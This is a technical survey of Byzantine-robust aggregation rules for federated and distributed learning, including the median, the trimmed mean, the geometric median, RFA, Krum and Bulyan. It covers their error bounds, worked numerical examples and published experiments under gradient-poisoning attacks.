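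‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L+λ))ᵀ · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + (2/λ)·Δ.

The initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round, which leaves an error proportional to Δ. Up to logarithms and factors that depend on d, Δ is of order

- δ/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the median,
- δ/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean.

Unlike Krum's guarantee, these bounds don't require the noise to be small compared with the gradient, and the remaining error approaches zero as s grows.

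The term 1/√(ns) is ordinary sampling error. Even if every client were honest, an average over all ns examples would be off by about this much.

The term δ/√s is the error that Byzantine clients cause. An honest client averages s examples, so each coordinate of its gradient has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√s. If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine and all send huge values, the median of all received values is the 56th percentile of the honest values instead of the 50th. For Gaussian noise, this is 0.14 standard deviations too high. When δ is small, the shift is proportional to δ. Once f exceeds about √n, this term is larger than the sampling error, and adding clients helps little unless it also lowers the Byzantine fraction. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid either term.

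The median's extra term, 1/s, comes from skewness. If the noise is lopsided, its median differs from its mean, and adding clients does not reduce the difference. Averaging over s examples brings the distribution of each client's number closer to a bell curve. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the probability that a client's number falls below any given value differs from the bell curve's by at most 0.4748·γ/√s, where γ is the absolute skewness, the expected cubed size of the noise in one example divided by the cube of its standard deviation. The median can therefore be off by a percentile shift of order 1/√s. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of a client's average, also of order 1/√s, gives 1/s. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, call the corresponding term in their bound a "bias". For exponentially distributed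 examples with mean 1, the median of an average of ten is about 0.967 rather than 1, however many clients report.

The trimmed mean discards only the tails of the honest numbers, so any bias from skewness fits within its δ/√s term. For the median, the 1/s term does not matter if s is at least n, because it is then no larger than 1/√(ns), or if s is at least 1/δ², because it is then no larger than δ/√s. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine, the second condition requires only 100 examples per client.

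Similar results hold for losses that are not strongly convex. If the loss is still convex, it comes within about 16·‖θ₀ − θ*‖·Δ of its minimum after L·‖θ₀ − θ*‖/Δ rounds. If the loss is not convex, the gradient's length is at most √2·Δ in at least one of the first 2L·(Q(θ₀) − Q(θ*))/Δ² rounds.

A small gradient may only mean that training has reached a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that Byzantine clients can create a fake local minimum near a saddle point even if the server uses a robust rule. In the paper's algorithm, ByzantinePGD, the server moves the parameters by a random amount whenever the gradient becomes small. If training then carries the parameters far away, they were at a saddle point, and training continues from the new position.

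### Assumptions, trimming and dimension

The median's bounds assume that the gradient of a single example has bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness. The trimmed mean's bounds need a stronger condition: each coordinate of this gradient must be sub-exponential, so that very large values are exponentially rare. The condition is stronger because the trimmed mean averages all the values that survive trimming, which can include Byzantine values placed at the edge of the honest range. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* bounds the resulting error by 3b/(n − 2b) times the largest honest deviation when all honest numbers share the same true value. With sub-exponential noise, that largest deviation grows only logarithmically with the number of clients.

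The trimmed mean also requires b to be at least f. With less trimming, attackers can drive the output to infinity (*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, 2025). For example, if two attackers both send a million and b is 1, one of those values remains in the average. Too much trimming weakens the error guarantee. For rules designed to withstand b Byzantine clients when only f are present, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that the best possible bound on the squared error, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, is proportional to b/(n − f − b). With 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, this ratio triples if the server prepares for 8 instead of 4.

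The median needs no estimate of f because it always trims as much as possible. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that, if the server knows f, the trimmed mean's robustness by this measure is of the best possible order.

The dimension factors omitted so far are large. Yin and colleagues, who also wrote *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, include these factors in the error of the aggregated gradient and compare both rules with iterative filtering, which repeatedly removes outlying vectors.

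| Rule | Error in the aggregated gradient, without logarithms |
|---|---|
| Median | δ√d/√s + d/√(ns) + √d/s |
| Trimmed mean | δd/√s + d/√(ns) |
| Iterative filtering | √δ/√s + √d/√(ns) |

The error caused by attackers is smaller for the median than for filtering only if the number of parameters, d, is below about 1/δ, where δ is the fraction of clients that are Byzantine. If 5% of clients are Byzantine, this means fewer than about 20 parameters.

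Some of this dependence on d comes from reusing the same examples in every round. The parameters then depend on the data, and Byzantine clients can influence that dependence, so the proof has to bound the error at all parameter settings at once. It does so on a fine grid whose number of points grows exponentially with d. One consequence is that the median's theorem requires

δ + √(d·log(…)/(n(1−δ))) + 0.4748·S/√s < 1/2,

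where S bounds the absolute skewness and the omitted argument of the logarithm grows with n and s. If the logarithm is at least 1, the clients must outnumber the parameters by more than four to one. No neural network of practical size meets this condition.

In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by letting clients draw fresh examples in each round. They assume only that a client's gradient has variance at most σ², and prove that the trimmed mean's expected squared error is at most

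2(b+1)(n−f)/(n−b−f)² · σ².

For n = 100 and b = f = 5, this is 0.14σ², compared with 0.01σ² for plain averaging without attackers. The result is called dimension-free, although σ² adds up the noise of all d coordinates and usually grows with d. The weaker assumption also worsens the error, which is now proportional to √δ instead of δ. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), neither coordinate-wise rule can do better than this when the noise is known only to have bounded covariance.

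### Tests on handwritten digits

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* divides the 60,000 MNIST training images at random among the clients. In the gradient descent tests, Byzantine clients replace each label y with 9 − y and compute their gradients correctly, so none of the gradient values they send is extreme. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and method | Clients (Byzantine) | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
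|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 40 (2) | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional neural network, gradient descent | 10 (1) | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 (1) | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

With logistic regression, two Byzantine clients out of forty lowered the plain average's accuracy by 11.2 points, and both robust rules recovered nearly all of the loss. The median did slightly better than the trimmed mean. Each client held 1,500 images, far more than the number of clients, so there is no theoretical reason to expect the median's 1/s term to matter. The results are evidence about how the rules perform, but they don't test the median's theorem, which would require more than 31,000 clients for a model with 7,840 weights (784 pixels times ten digits).

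Both rules protected the neural network less completely. In that experiment, each client used a tenth of its images per round. The median finished 6.9 points below the run without attackers, and the trimmed mean finished 3.6 points below it. The median may have done worse because, with only ten clients, it bases each coordinate on two numbers, while the trimmed mean averages eight. Neither robust rule was run without attackers, so the table doesn't show how much of each drop came from the attack and how much from the rule itself.

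In the one-round method, each client minimizes the loss on its own data and sends the finished model to the server once, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of these models. For strongly convex quadratic losses, the method achieves the same rate as gradient descent with the median. The test used logistic regression, whose loss is not quadratic, and the Byzantine client trained on random labels. The median still recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. Without attackers, the one-round method scored 91.8 and gradient descent scored 88.0 on the same kind of model, so the gradient descent runs had probably not converged.

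### MeaMed and Phocas

Trimming discards b honest numbers from one end of each coordinate even when all the Byzantine numbers are at the other end. Two variants are designed to keep more of the honest numbers. MeaMed, short for "mean around median", averages the n − f numbers nearest to the median. Phocas averages the n − b numbers nearest to the trimmed mean. In the running example, both drop only 20 and −20 and return exactly the honest mean, (1.5, 2).

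In tests by Xie and colleagues, six of the 20 clients sent huge reversed gradients. MeaMed and Phocas trained as if there were no attack, while the median and the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions. The median failed because six huge numbers at one end of the sorted list shift it to about the 30th percentile of the honest numbers, roughly half a standard deviation from their centre and always against the gradient. This reverses the step in any coordinate where the noise is more than about twice the gradient.

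Xie and colleagues still recommend the median for most applications, partly because they consider this attack hard to carry out. That seems optimistic, because an attacker needs only the sign of the honest sum in each coordinate to attack the median, and someone with similar data could often estimate that sign.

MeaMed and Phocas are also less safe than this test suggests, because the attackers' values were extreme enough for both rules to exclude them all. If the seventh client in the running example instead sends 3.5 in the first coordinate, both rules keep 3.5, drop the honest 0 and return 2.08, whereas the median is 2, the trimmed mean is 1.8 and the honest mean is 1.5. The output can also fall outside the range of honest values. If three honest clients send 0, 3 and 3 and two Byzantine clients each send 5.9, both rules average 3, 3 and 5.9 to get 3.97. The proven bounds are weaker too.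 MeaMed's resilience constant is √10 times the median's, and the bound on Phocas's squared error is 4σ² plus six times the trimmed mean's bound.

### Faults in different coordinates

The standard Byzantine model divides clients into honest and dishonest ones. If the received numbers are arranged in a table with one row per client and one column per coordinate, the bad numbers fill at most f whole rows. Xie and colleagues generalise this model by allowing up to f bad numbers in each column, in any rows, so every client's vector may be partly wrong. Such faults can arise during transmission, or when someone tampers with one of several servers that each hold part of the model.

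A rule has dimensional Byzantine resilience if it still meets the resilience conditions under these faults. Krum and other rules that return one of the received vectors lack this property, since every received vector may contain corrupted values. The median, the trimmed mean, MeaMed and Phocas have it if f is less than n/2 (and b is at least f), because their proofs treat each coordinate separately.

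Xie and colleagues tested this by dividing a model's parameters among 20 servers. On one server, each number received had a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by −10²⁰. If that server handled 10,000 coordinates, a given client's numbers would all arrive intact less than 1% of the time, but the chance that ten of the 20 clients' numbers would be bad in any one coordinate would be practically zero. Only the four coordinate-wise rules converged, slightly more slowly than averaging did without faults. The median did slightly better than MeaMed, and the trimmed mean slightly better than Phocas. They attribute both differences to the inaccurate setting of f = 8.

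Treating the columns separately is safe under such faults, but it wastes information when coordinates are related. For example, if two coordinates are equal in every honest vector, a server could use one to repair the other. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) studies the corresponding problem in statistics and proves that achieving the lowest possible error requires using these relationships to recover the damaged entries before estimating the mean.

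## Geometric median and median of means

The geometric median of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to them:

GM(V₁, …, Vₙ) = the z that minimises ‖z − V₁‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖.

When d = 1, the geometric median is the ordinary median. It is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line.

In the running example, with the attacker at (20, −20), the geometric median is about (1.48, 1.67). This is 0.33 from the honest mean, compared with 0.36 for the trimmed mean and 0.5 for both Krum and the coordinate-wise median. The error is almost as large without the attacker, since the geometric median of the six honest vectors alone is about (1.19, 1.93), which is 0.32 from their mean.

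The medoid minimises the same total distance but must be one of the received vectors. In this example it is (1, 2), with a total distance of 36.1 compared with 35.7 for the geometric median. The medoid keeps all the noise in one client's vector, and an attacker can defeat it by corrupting a single coordinate. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) describes Krum as a medoid-based rule and proves that it gives no bounded approximation of the geometric median.

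The geometric median also differs from the coordinate-wise median in that it does not depend on the choice of axes and always lies in the convex hull of the vectors. For the three honest clients that sent (1, 1, −5), (1, −5, 1) and (−5, 1, 1), the coordinate-wise median pointed in the direction opposite to the honest mean. Their geometric median equals that mean, (−1, −1, −1).

### Why distance gives an attacker no extra pull

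*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) describes the geometric median as an equilibrium of forces. Each input pulls the point z towards itself with a force of exactly 1, and z comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

Σ (Vᵢ − z)/‖Vᵢ − z‖ = 0.

For the average, the corresponding condition is Σ (Vᵢ − z) = 0, so each input pulls in proportion to its distance. At the honest mean, the attacker at (20, −20) pulls the average with a force of about 29 but the geometric median with a force of 1. Moving the attacker to (2000, −2000) shifts the geometric median to just (1.50, 1.69), approximately, and only because the direction of the pull changes slightly.

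The same picture shows why a minority cannot drag the point away. Suppose all the honest vectors lie within a distance r of some point c, and z is at a larger distance D from c. Seen from z, the honest vectors all lie in roughly the direction of c, so each pulls z towards c with a force of at least √(1 − r²/D²). The f Byzantine clients can pull the other way with a total force of at most f. The forces can balance only if (n − f)·√(1 − r²/D²) ≤ f, which means

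D ≤ C·r, with C = (1 − δ)/√(1 − 2δ).

The constant C is 1.03 when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine and 1.34 when two fifths are, and it grows without bound as the fraction approaches one half. In the example, all the honest vectors lie within 1.80 of their mean, so no message from the seventh client can move the geometric median more than 1.83 from that mean.

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* uses a looser constant, 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), but its version also covers approximate solutions. If the total distance is within a factor 1 + γ of the minimum, the extra error is proportional to γ times the length of the longest vector. An attacker could exploit this by sending a very long vector, so the server in the paper first discards vectors longer than a set threshold.

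### Computing it by repeated weighted averages

No general formula gives the geometric median, but rearranging the equilibrium condition shows that it is a weighted average of the inputs, with each weight equal to one over the input's distance from z. Weiszfeld's method guesses z, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess and repeats. The original method divides by zero if a guess lands on an input. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, analyse a smoothed version that never divides by less than a small number ν:

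wᵢ = 1/max(ν, ‖z − Vᵢ‖), new z = Σ wᵢVᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

For the seven example vectors, starting from their plain average (4.14, −1.14), the first step uses these weights:

| Vector | Distance | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 5.20 | 0.192 | 12.8% |
| (1, 1) | 3.80 | 0.263 | 17.6% |
| (1, 2) | 4.44 | 0.225 | 15.0% |
| (2, 1) | 3.03 | 0.330 | 22.0% |
| (2, 3) | 4.66 | 0.214 | 14.3% |
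| (3, 3) | 4.30 | 0.233 | 15.5% |
| (20, −20) | 24.64 | 0.041 | 2.7% |

The weighted average is (2.06, 1.31). One step cuts the attacker's share from 14.3% to 2.7% and makes the harmful update usable. The next two steps give (1.78, 1.42) and (1.65, 1.51).

Pillutla and colleagues prove that the total distance comes within ε of its minimum after on the order of 1/ε² steps, or 1/ε steps if the geometric median is not too close to any input. In their tests, three to five steps were enough for a good solution.

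### Robust Federated Aggregation

Krum and the coordinate-wise rules need to see every client's vector. Many federated systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server a weighted average of the vectors but none of the vectors themselves. Weiszfeld's method needs only weighted averages, so Pillutla and colleagues built their rule, Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA, also known as robust federated averaging), on top of such a protocol:

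1. The server broadcasts its current guess z.
2. Each client measures the distance from z to its own model and computes its own weight, which is also proportional to its number of training examples.
3. The protocol returns the weighted average, which becomes the next z.

RFA repeats this three times per round of training, so it costs three times as much communication as plain averaging.

Step 2 is vulnerable because a dishonest client could report a false weight or change its vector between steps. RFA therefore assumes that even corrupted clients follow the aggregation steps. They may train on corrupted data or submit an arbitrary model, but they are not fully Byzantine. According to Pillutla and colleagues, no rule built from a finite number of secure averages can withstand fully Byzantine clients. A server that sees the vectors can compute the weights itself, so it does not need this assumption.

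RFA's guarantee holds if corrupted clients have a share θ of the total weight that is below one half. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L, an exact geometric median has a loss within

4L/(1 − 2θ)² · max ‖Vᵢ − θ*‖²

of the minimum, where θ* is the best parameter setting and the maximum is over honest clients' models. Because the limit applies to weight and not to the number of clients, clients with a lot of data matter more. In one of the paper's datasets, the largest client held 70,600 examples and the median client 1,170, so corrupting the largest would count as much as corrupting about 60 typical ones.

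Pillutla and colleagues also prove convergence for least-squares problems with i.i.d. data. The loss converges to its minimum if clients double their local training steps every round, but stops at a noise floor above the minimum if the number of steps is fixed.

The experiments used handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and lines from 628 Shakespeare roles, with up to a quarter of the clients corrupted. In the strongest attack, corrupted clients chose their models so that the plain average became the negative of what it should have been. RFA converged under this attack, while federated averaging diverged in all but one setting, a language model with 1% corruption, where a given round had only about a 5% chance of including an attacker.

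The benefit was smaller when corrupted clients only trained on bad data (negative images or reversed text). In these cases, RFA was more robust than federated averaging for a linear model, but about equal to it for the neural networks. With little or no corruption, the two methods made similar progress per round, but RFA needed about three times the communication to reach the same accuracy.

### Averaging in groups first

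The noise floor in RFA's theorem does not fall as more clients participate. The bound D ≤ C·r has the same limitation, since r is at least roughly a typical honest client's error. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* notes that the standard analysis shows only that the output is as accurate as one honest client's, with an error of order 1/√s even when nobody attacks.

This is often pessimistic because symmetric noise cancels out, but it can be accurate when the noise is lopsided. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each honest gradient is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The true gradient is 0.4, but the geometric median of a thousand such gradients is almost certainly 0. Its error is 0.4, while a single client's gradient is off by 0.4 or 0.6. If the server first averages the gradients in groups of four, the median of many group averages is 0.5, and the error falls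 to 0.1.

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* uses the median of means. Before training, the server divides the n clients into k equal groups. In each round it averages the gradients within each group, then takes the geometric median of the k averages. Setting k = 1 gives the plain average, and k = n gives the plain geometric median. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) later applied random grouping to heterogeneous data.

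Averaging n/k honest gradients divides their noise by √(n/k). But one Byzantine client controls the average of its whole group, so f of them can spoil f groups, and the method fails unless these are a minority. The theorem therefore requires

2(1 + ε)f ≤ k ≤ n

for some fixed ε > 0. With 20 clients and f = 4, groups of four make only five groups. If the attackers are in different groups, they spoil four of the five and control the result, although 80% of the clients are honest.

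Ten groups of two would be safe, because at most four could be spoiled, but the benefit is small. If every honest gradient is about σ from the true gradient, the error of the plain geometric median is at most 1.03σ by the force argument. With ten groups, the noise falls to σ/√2 but C rises to 1.34, so the limit is 0.95σ. Grouping helps much more when attackers are rare. With one Byzantine client among the twenty, four groups of five lower the limit from 1.00σ to 0.47σ.

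For strongly convex losses and i.i.d. data, the paper proves that the final parameters have an error of order √(dk/(ns)). Choosing k just above 2f gives √(dδ/s), and with no attackers k = 1 gives √(d/(ns)). Leaving out d, the error is therefore of order

√(δ/s) + 1/√(ns).

A larger k tolerates more attackers but weakens the bound, although the paper suggests the trade-off may come from the proof rather than the method. The error from attackers is proportional to √δ, compared with δ for the trimmed mean, so it is about three times as large when a tenth of the clients are Byzantine. The comparison reverses for large models, because the trimmed mean's bound on this error, δd/√s, exceeds this method's bound, √(dδ/s), once d is greater than 1/δ.

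These bounds are hard to apply to neural networks because the theorem requires each group to hold at least on the order of d·log(ns/k) examples. A model with a million parameters would need millions of examples per group. Pooling still makes the condition easier to meet than if every client had to hold that many.

Even without attackers, median-type rules can need many more clients than averaging to reach the same accuracy, according to *Robust and efficient aggregation for distributed learning* (2022).

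### Huber and truncated losses

The geometric median gives every vector the same pull, even honest ones very close to z. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2023), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, replace the distance with the Huber loss, which is x²/2 for distances x up to a threshold τ and τx − τ²/2 beyond it. Nearby vectors then pull in proportion to their distance, as in an average, and distant ones pull with a constant force τ. A very large τ gives the average, and a very small one gives the geometric median. Pillutla and colleagues' smoothed objective is a Huber loss with τ = ν, up to a scale factor and a constant. Zhao and colleagues likewise compute their rule with an adjusted Weiszfeld method.

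However, a distant attacker still pulls with force τ. In the running example with τ = 3, the Huber rule returns about (1.82, 1.62), 0.5 from the honest mean. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that far outliers bias the Huber rule whenever honest gradients differ and the outliers' pulls do not cancel. They show the same for centered clipping, which they prove is equivalent to the Huber rule. Their alternative, the truncated-quadratic loss, is constant beyond τ, so distant vectors do not pull. Minimizing it in the example gives exactly (1.5, 2) if the search starts at the coordinate-wise median, (2, 2).

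The starting point matters because this loss is not convex. A search that starts from the plain average, (4.14, −1.14), never moves, because every vector is more than 3 away and exerts no pull. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adjusting τ at each step, using median-based estimates of the honest mean and spread. An attacker who stays just inside the threshold can still exert a pull of nearly τ, and Wang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound for both losses.

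They tested the rules on MNIST with 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, and sorted half of the training data by label so that honest clients' data differed. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for four of the six attacks. Bit-flipping reverses the sign of gradients. Inner product manipulation normally sends the honest clients' mean with its sign reversed, and here they also multiplied it by seven. ALIE ("a little is enough") and mimic send vectors that look much like honest ones.

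| Rule | Bit-flipping | Inner product manipulation | ALIE | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median (RFA) | 9.6 | 91.1 | 92.3 | 94.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.1 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Huber | 9.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.4 | 96.4 | 93.4 | 95.0 |

The truncated loss did best against the first two attacks, while Huber did better against ALIE and mimic, whose vectors are too close to the honest ones for truncation to remove. RFA's and Huber's accuracies of about 10% are no better than guessing among ten digits, but results under these attacks varied greatly between runs. With five attackers instead of six, Huber averaged 32% against inner product manipulation, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Krum's average under bit-flipping rose from 13% to 66% as the number of attackers grew from five to seven. More attackers should not make a rule more accurate,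 so some of these averages probably reflect how many runs happened to collapse.

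## How high dimension helps an attacker, and Bulyan's answer

Krum and the medoid select a vector by its distance from the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that such rules give attackers more leeway as models grow, because distance combines the differences in all coordinates into one number. A large disagreement in one coordinate can therefore produce the same distance as a small disagreement in every coordinate. The paper's remedy, Bulyan, adds a separate check on each coordinate.

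### A thousand standard deviations in one coordinate

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the noise in each coordinate of an honest gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared errors add up to about 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100, so each honest gradient lies about 10 from the honest mean, and any two lie about 14 apart. An attacker sends the honest mean with 10 added to a single coordinate. This vector is √(100 + 100), or about 14, from each honest gradient, so by distance it looks like one of them, even though the attacked coordinate is off by a thousand standard deviations. In general, an attacker can shift one coordinate by about √d times the noise in that coordinate, which equals the total noise σ.

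Colluding attackers get more room. In the attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues, all f Byzantine clients send the same vector, the honest mean plus an error γ in one coordinate, with γ as large as the rule will still accept. Krum scores each vector by its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Each Byzantine vector has f − 1 copies at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours count, each at a squared distance of about σ² + γ². If γ exceeds σ, an honest vector's nearest neighbours are all honest, at squared distances of about 2σ². Krum therefore selects the Byzantine vector as long as

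(n − 2f − 1)(σ² + γ²) < (n − f − 2)·2σ², or γ < σ·√((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

A similar calculation gives the limit for the medoid, which the paper calls GeoMed. The table shows both limits for the numbers of clients in the paper's experiments.

| Clients (Byzantine) | Largest error, Krum | Largest error, medoid |
|---|---|---|
| 39 (9) | 1.3σ | 1.7σ |
| 39 (18) | 4.2σ | 9.4σ |
| 57 (27) | 5.2σ | 13.6σ |

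With 57 clients and the million-parameter model, Krum would accept an error of about 52, or 5,200 standard deviations. The attacker does not need to see the honest gradients, because it can use its own accurate estimate of the gradient in place of their mean.

A server could instead measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. An attacker would then gain no advantage by concentrating the error in one coordinate, but could shift every coordinate at once without increasing the distance much.

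### How training can converge to a useless model

Krum's convergence theorem guarantees that the gradient approaches zero, but a neural network's loss has many points with zero gradient, some of which give poor models. Suppose that, along the attacked coordinate, the loss has a deep valley at 0, a shallow one at 50 and a ridge at 25, and that the honest gradient there never exceeds 1 in size. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of −10 moves the parameter by at least 0.9 per round, so a parameter that starts at 0 crosses the ridge within 28 rounds. The attacker can then stop, and honest gradients carry the parameter to the bottom of the shallow valley, where the gradient is zero, as the theorem guarantees.

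This explains how the attack can be compatible with the theorem, but it may not be what happened in the experiments. The theorem requires the gradient to be longer than η·σ, and η is about 209 for 57 clients, 27 of them Byzantine. An error of 5.2σ would turn such a gradient by less than two degrees. The paper used batches of 83 images on MNIST, and noise that low relative to the gradient is implausible with batches of that size. Krum therefore probably failed on MNIST under conditions the theorem does not cover.

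In their later paper on multi-Bulyan, El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule weakly resilient if training converges to a stationary point. Strong resilience also requires each coordinate of the output to be, on average, within O(1/√d) of the same coordinate of some honest gradient. They consider weak resilience sufficient against attackers with no more computing power than the server, since finding the most harmful acceptable vector could take about 10²⁰ operations per round with a billion parameters and 100 clients. This seems to underestimate such attackers, because the single-coordinate attack needs only an estimate of the honest mean and a suitable γ, which can be computed easily from the formula above.

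### Bulyan's two stages

Bulyan works on top of another rule, such as Krum. Its name refers to Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. In the original version:

1. The server applies the base rule to the received vectors, moves the vector closest to the rule's output into a selection set, and repeats this with the remaining vectors until it has selected θ = n − 2f. With Krum, the closest vector is the output itself.
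2. In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the β = θ − 2f values nearest to it.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates slightly less than a quarter of clients being Byzantine, while Krum tolerates almost half. The selection set then has at least 2f + 3 members, of which at most f are Byzantine, so the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values.

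Bulyan's last two calls to the base rule have fewer than the 2f + 3 vectors that Krum requires, although El Mhamdi and colleagues state that every call has at least that many. Before the last call, the server has removed n − 2f − 1 vectors, which leaves 2f + 1. With f = 1, that is three vectors, and each score is a sum of no distances, so all the scores tie and the server selects by client number. The second stage still works, because it relies only on the number of Byzantine vectors in the selection.

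Later papers often use θ = n − 2f − 2, two fewer selections than the original. Examples include El-Mhamdi and colleagues, and Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. The last selection then has exactly 2f + 3 vectors to choose from, and the second stage averages n − 4f − 2 values. *FedGraM* (2025) still describes Bulyan with the original count.

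The running example has n = 7 and f = 1, the smallest number of clients that Bulyan allows for one attacker. With the later count, the server selects three vectors:

| Call to Krum | Vectors available | Distances per score | Selected vector | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 4 | (1, 2) | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | (1, 1) | 8 |
| Third | 5 | 2 | (2, 3) | 5 |

The second stage keeps only the median of each coordinate. The median of 1, 1, 2 is 1 and the median of 2, 1, 3 is 2, so the output is (1, 2), the same as Krum's. Two dimensions are too few to show Bulyan's advantage.

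### The bound on each coordinate

The main theoretical result is that, for every coordinate i and every honest client k, the output F satisfies

E|F[i] − g_k[i]| = O(σ/√d).

Each of the following steps in the proof needs a correction. The first is that every value averaged in the second stage lies between two honest values. The second is that the distance from the output to any honest value is therefore at most the distance between some two honest values. The third is that honest vectors are O(σ) apart, and dividing by √d gives the bound for one coordinate.

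First, as with MeaMed, a Byzantine value just outside the honest range can be among those nearest the median and so be included in the average. But at least one of the 2f excluded values is honest, and it lies at least as far from the median as any included value. An included Byzantine value can therefore be no farther from the median than the width of the honest range, so including it changes only the constant in the bound.

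The proof also treats the two bracketing honest values as ordinary random draws, but they are selected by their position in the sorted list and may be near the ends of the range. With Gaussian noise, the largest of 30 honest values is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, and this gap grows slowly with the number of clients. If the noise is known only to have bounded variance, the gap can grow in proportion to √n.

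Dividing by √d assumes that all coordinates are equally noisy. If a hundred of the million coordinates carried all the noise in the earlier example, each of those would have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.01, and attackers could move them correspondingly further. A safer form of the result bounds each coordinate's error by that coordinate's noise times a factor that depends on the number of clients.

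Bulyan still reduces how far an attacker can move one coordinate by a factor of about √d compared with Krum, whether the noise per coordinate or the total noise is held fixed. The paper's abstract can suggest a factor of d because it contrasts a margin that grows like √d with a bound of O(1/√d). The first figure assumes fixed noise per coordinate, and the second assumes fixed total noise.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also conclude that Bulyan inherits (α, f)-Byzantine resilience from its base rule, because every selected vector comes from a cone around the true gradient. Their proof treats the output as an average of β whole vectors, but Bulyan may average values from a different set of clients in each coordinate. The result can fall outside the cone. For example, the vectors (1, 1, −5), (1, −5, 1) and (−5, 1, 1) each point within 71 degrees of their mean, but their coordinate-wise median points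 in the opposite direction from that mean.

### Spreading the error out again

A limit of σ/√d in each of d coordinates still allows a total error of σ. Attackers can therefore spread the same total distance across all coordinates, shifting each by about one standard deviation. Their vectors are then no farther from the honest vectors than the honest vectors are from each other, so Krum selects them. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) uses small shifts of this kind to defeat both Krum and Bulyan.

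Bulyan's first stage can even make this attack more effective. Suppose there are 30 honest and 9 Byzantine clients, the noise is Gaussian, and the attackers send identical vectors shifted by just under one standard deviation in every coordinate. Krum selects all nine of these vectors and only 12 of the honest ones. In each coordinate, the median of the 21 selected values is off by nearly one standard deviation on average, compared with about 0.4 for the median of all 39. The plain coordinate-wise median also blocks the single-coordinate attack and tolerates more Byzantine clients than Bulyan.

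*Cronus* (2019) presents the two stages as complementary filters, one for whole vectors and one for coordinates. The first stage is useful when it removes attackers but otherwise discards honest information. Keeping the total error small in high dimensions requires a different kind of estimator, such as the one proposed in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023).

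### Experiments with the single-coordinate attack

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and one with a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared each rule with averaging only the honest gradients. They use "epoch" to mean one round of training.

| Test | Honest + Byzantine clients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
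| MNIST, attack only in the first 50 rounds | 30 + 27 | Krum and the medoid still useless after 1,000 rounds |
| CIFAR-10, attack in every round | 21 + 18 | Krum's accuracy down 33%; medoid useless |
| MNIST, learning rate 1 | 30 + 9 | Krum and the medoid fail; Bulyan matches the honest average |
| MNIST, learning rate 0.2 | 30 + 9 | Krum and the medoid learn slowly; Bulyan matches the honest average |
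| CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.25 | 30 + 9 | Only Bulyan unaffected |

In the first test, 950 rounds without any attack did not repair the damage from the first 50, as one would expect if the attack had pushed the parameters into a poor region of the loss. The medoid's worse result on CIFAR-10 also fits the calculation above, in which attackers have more than twice as much room against the medoid as against Krum. The learning rate matters because it determines how far a given error moves the parameters in one round.

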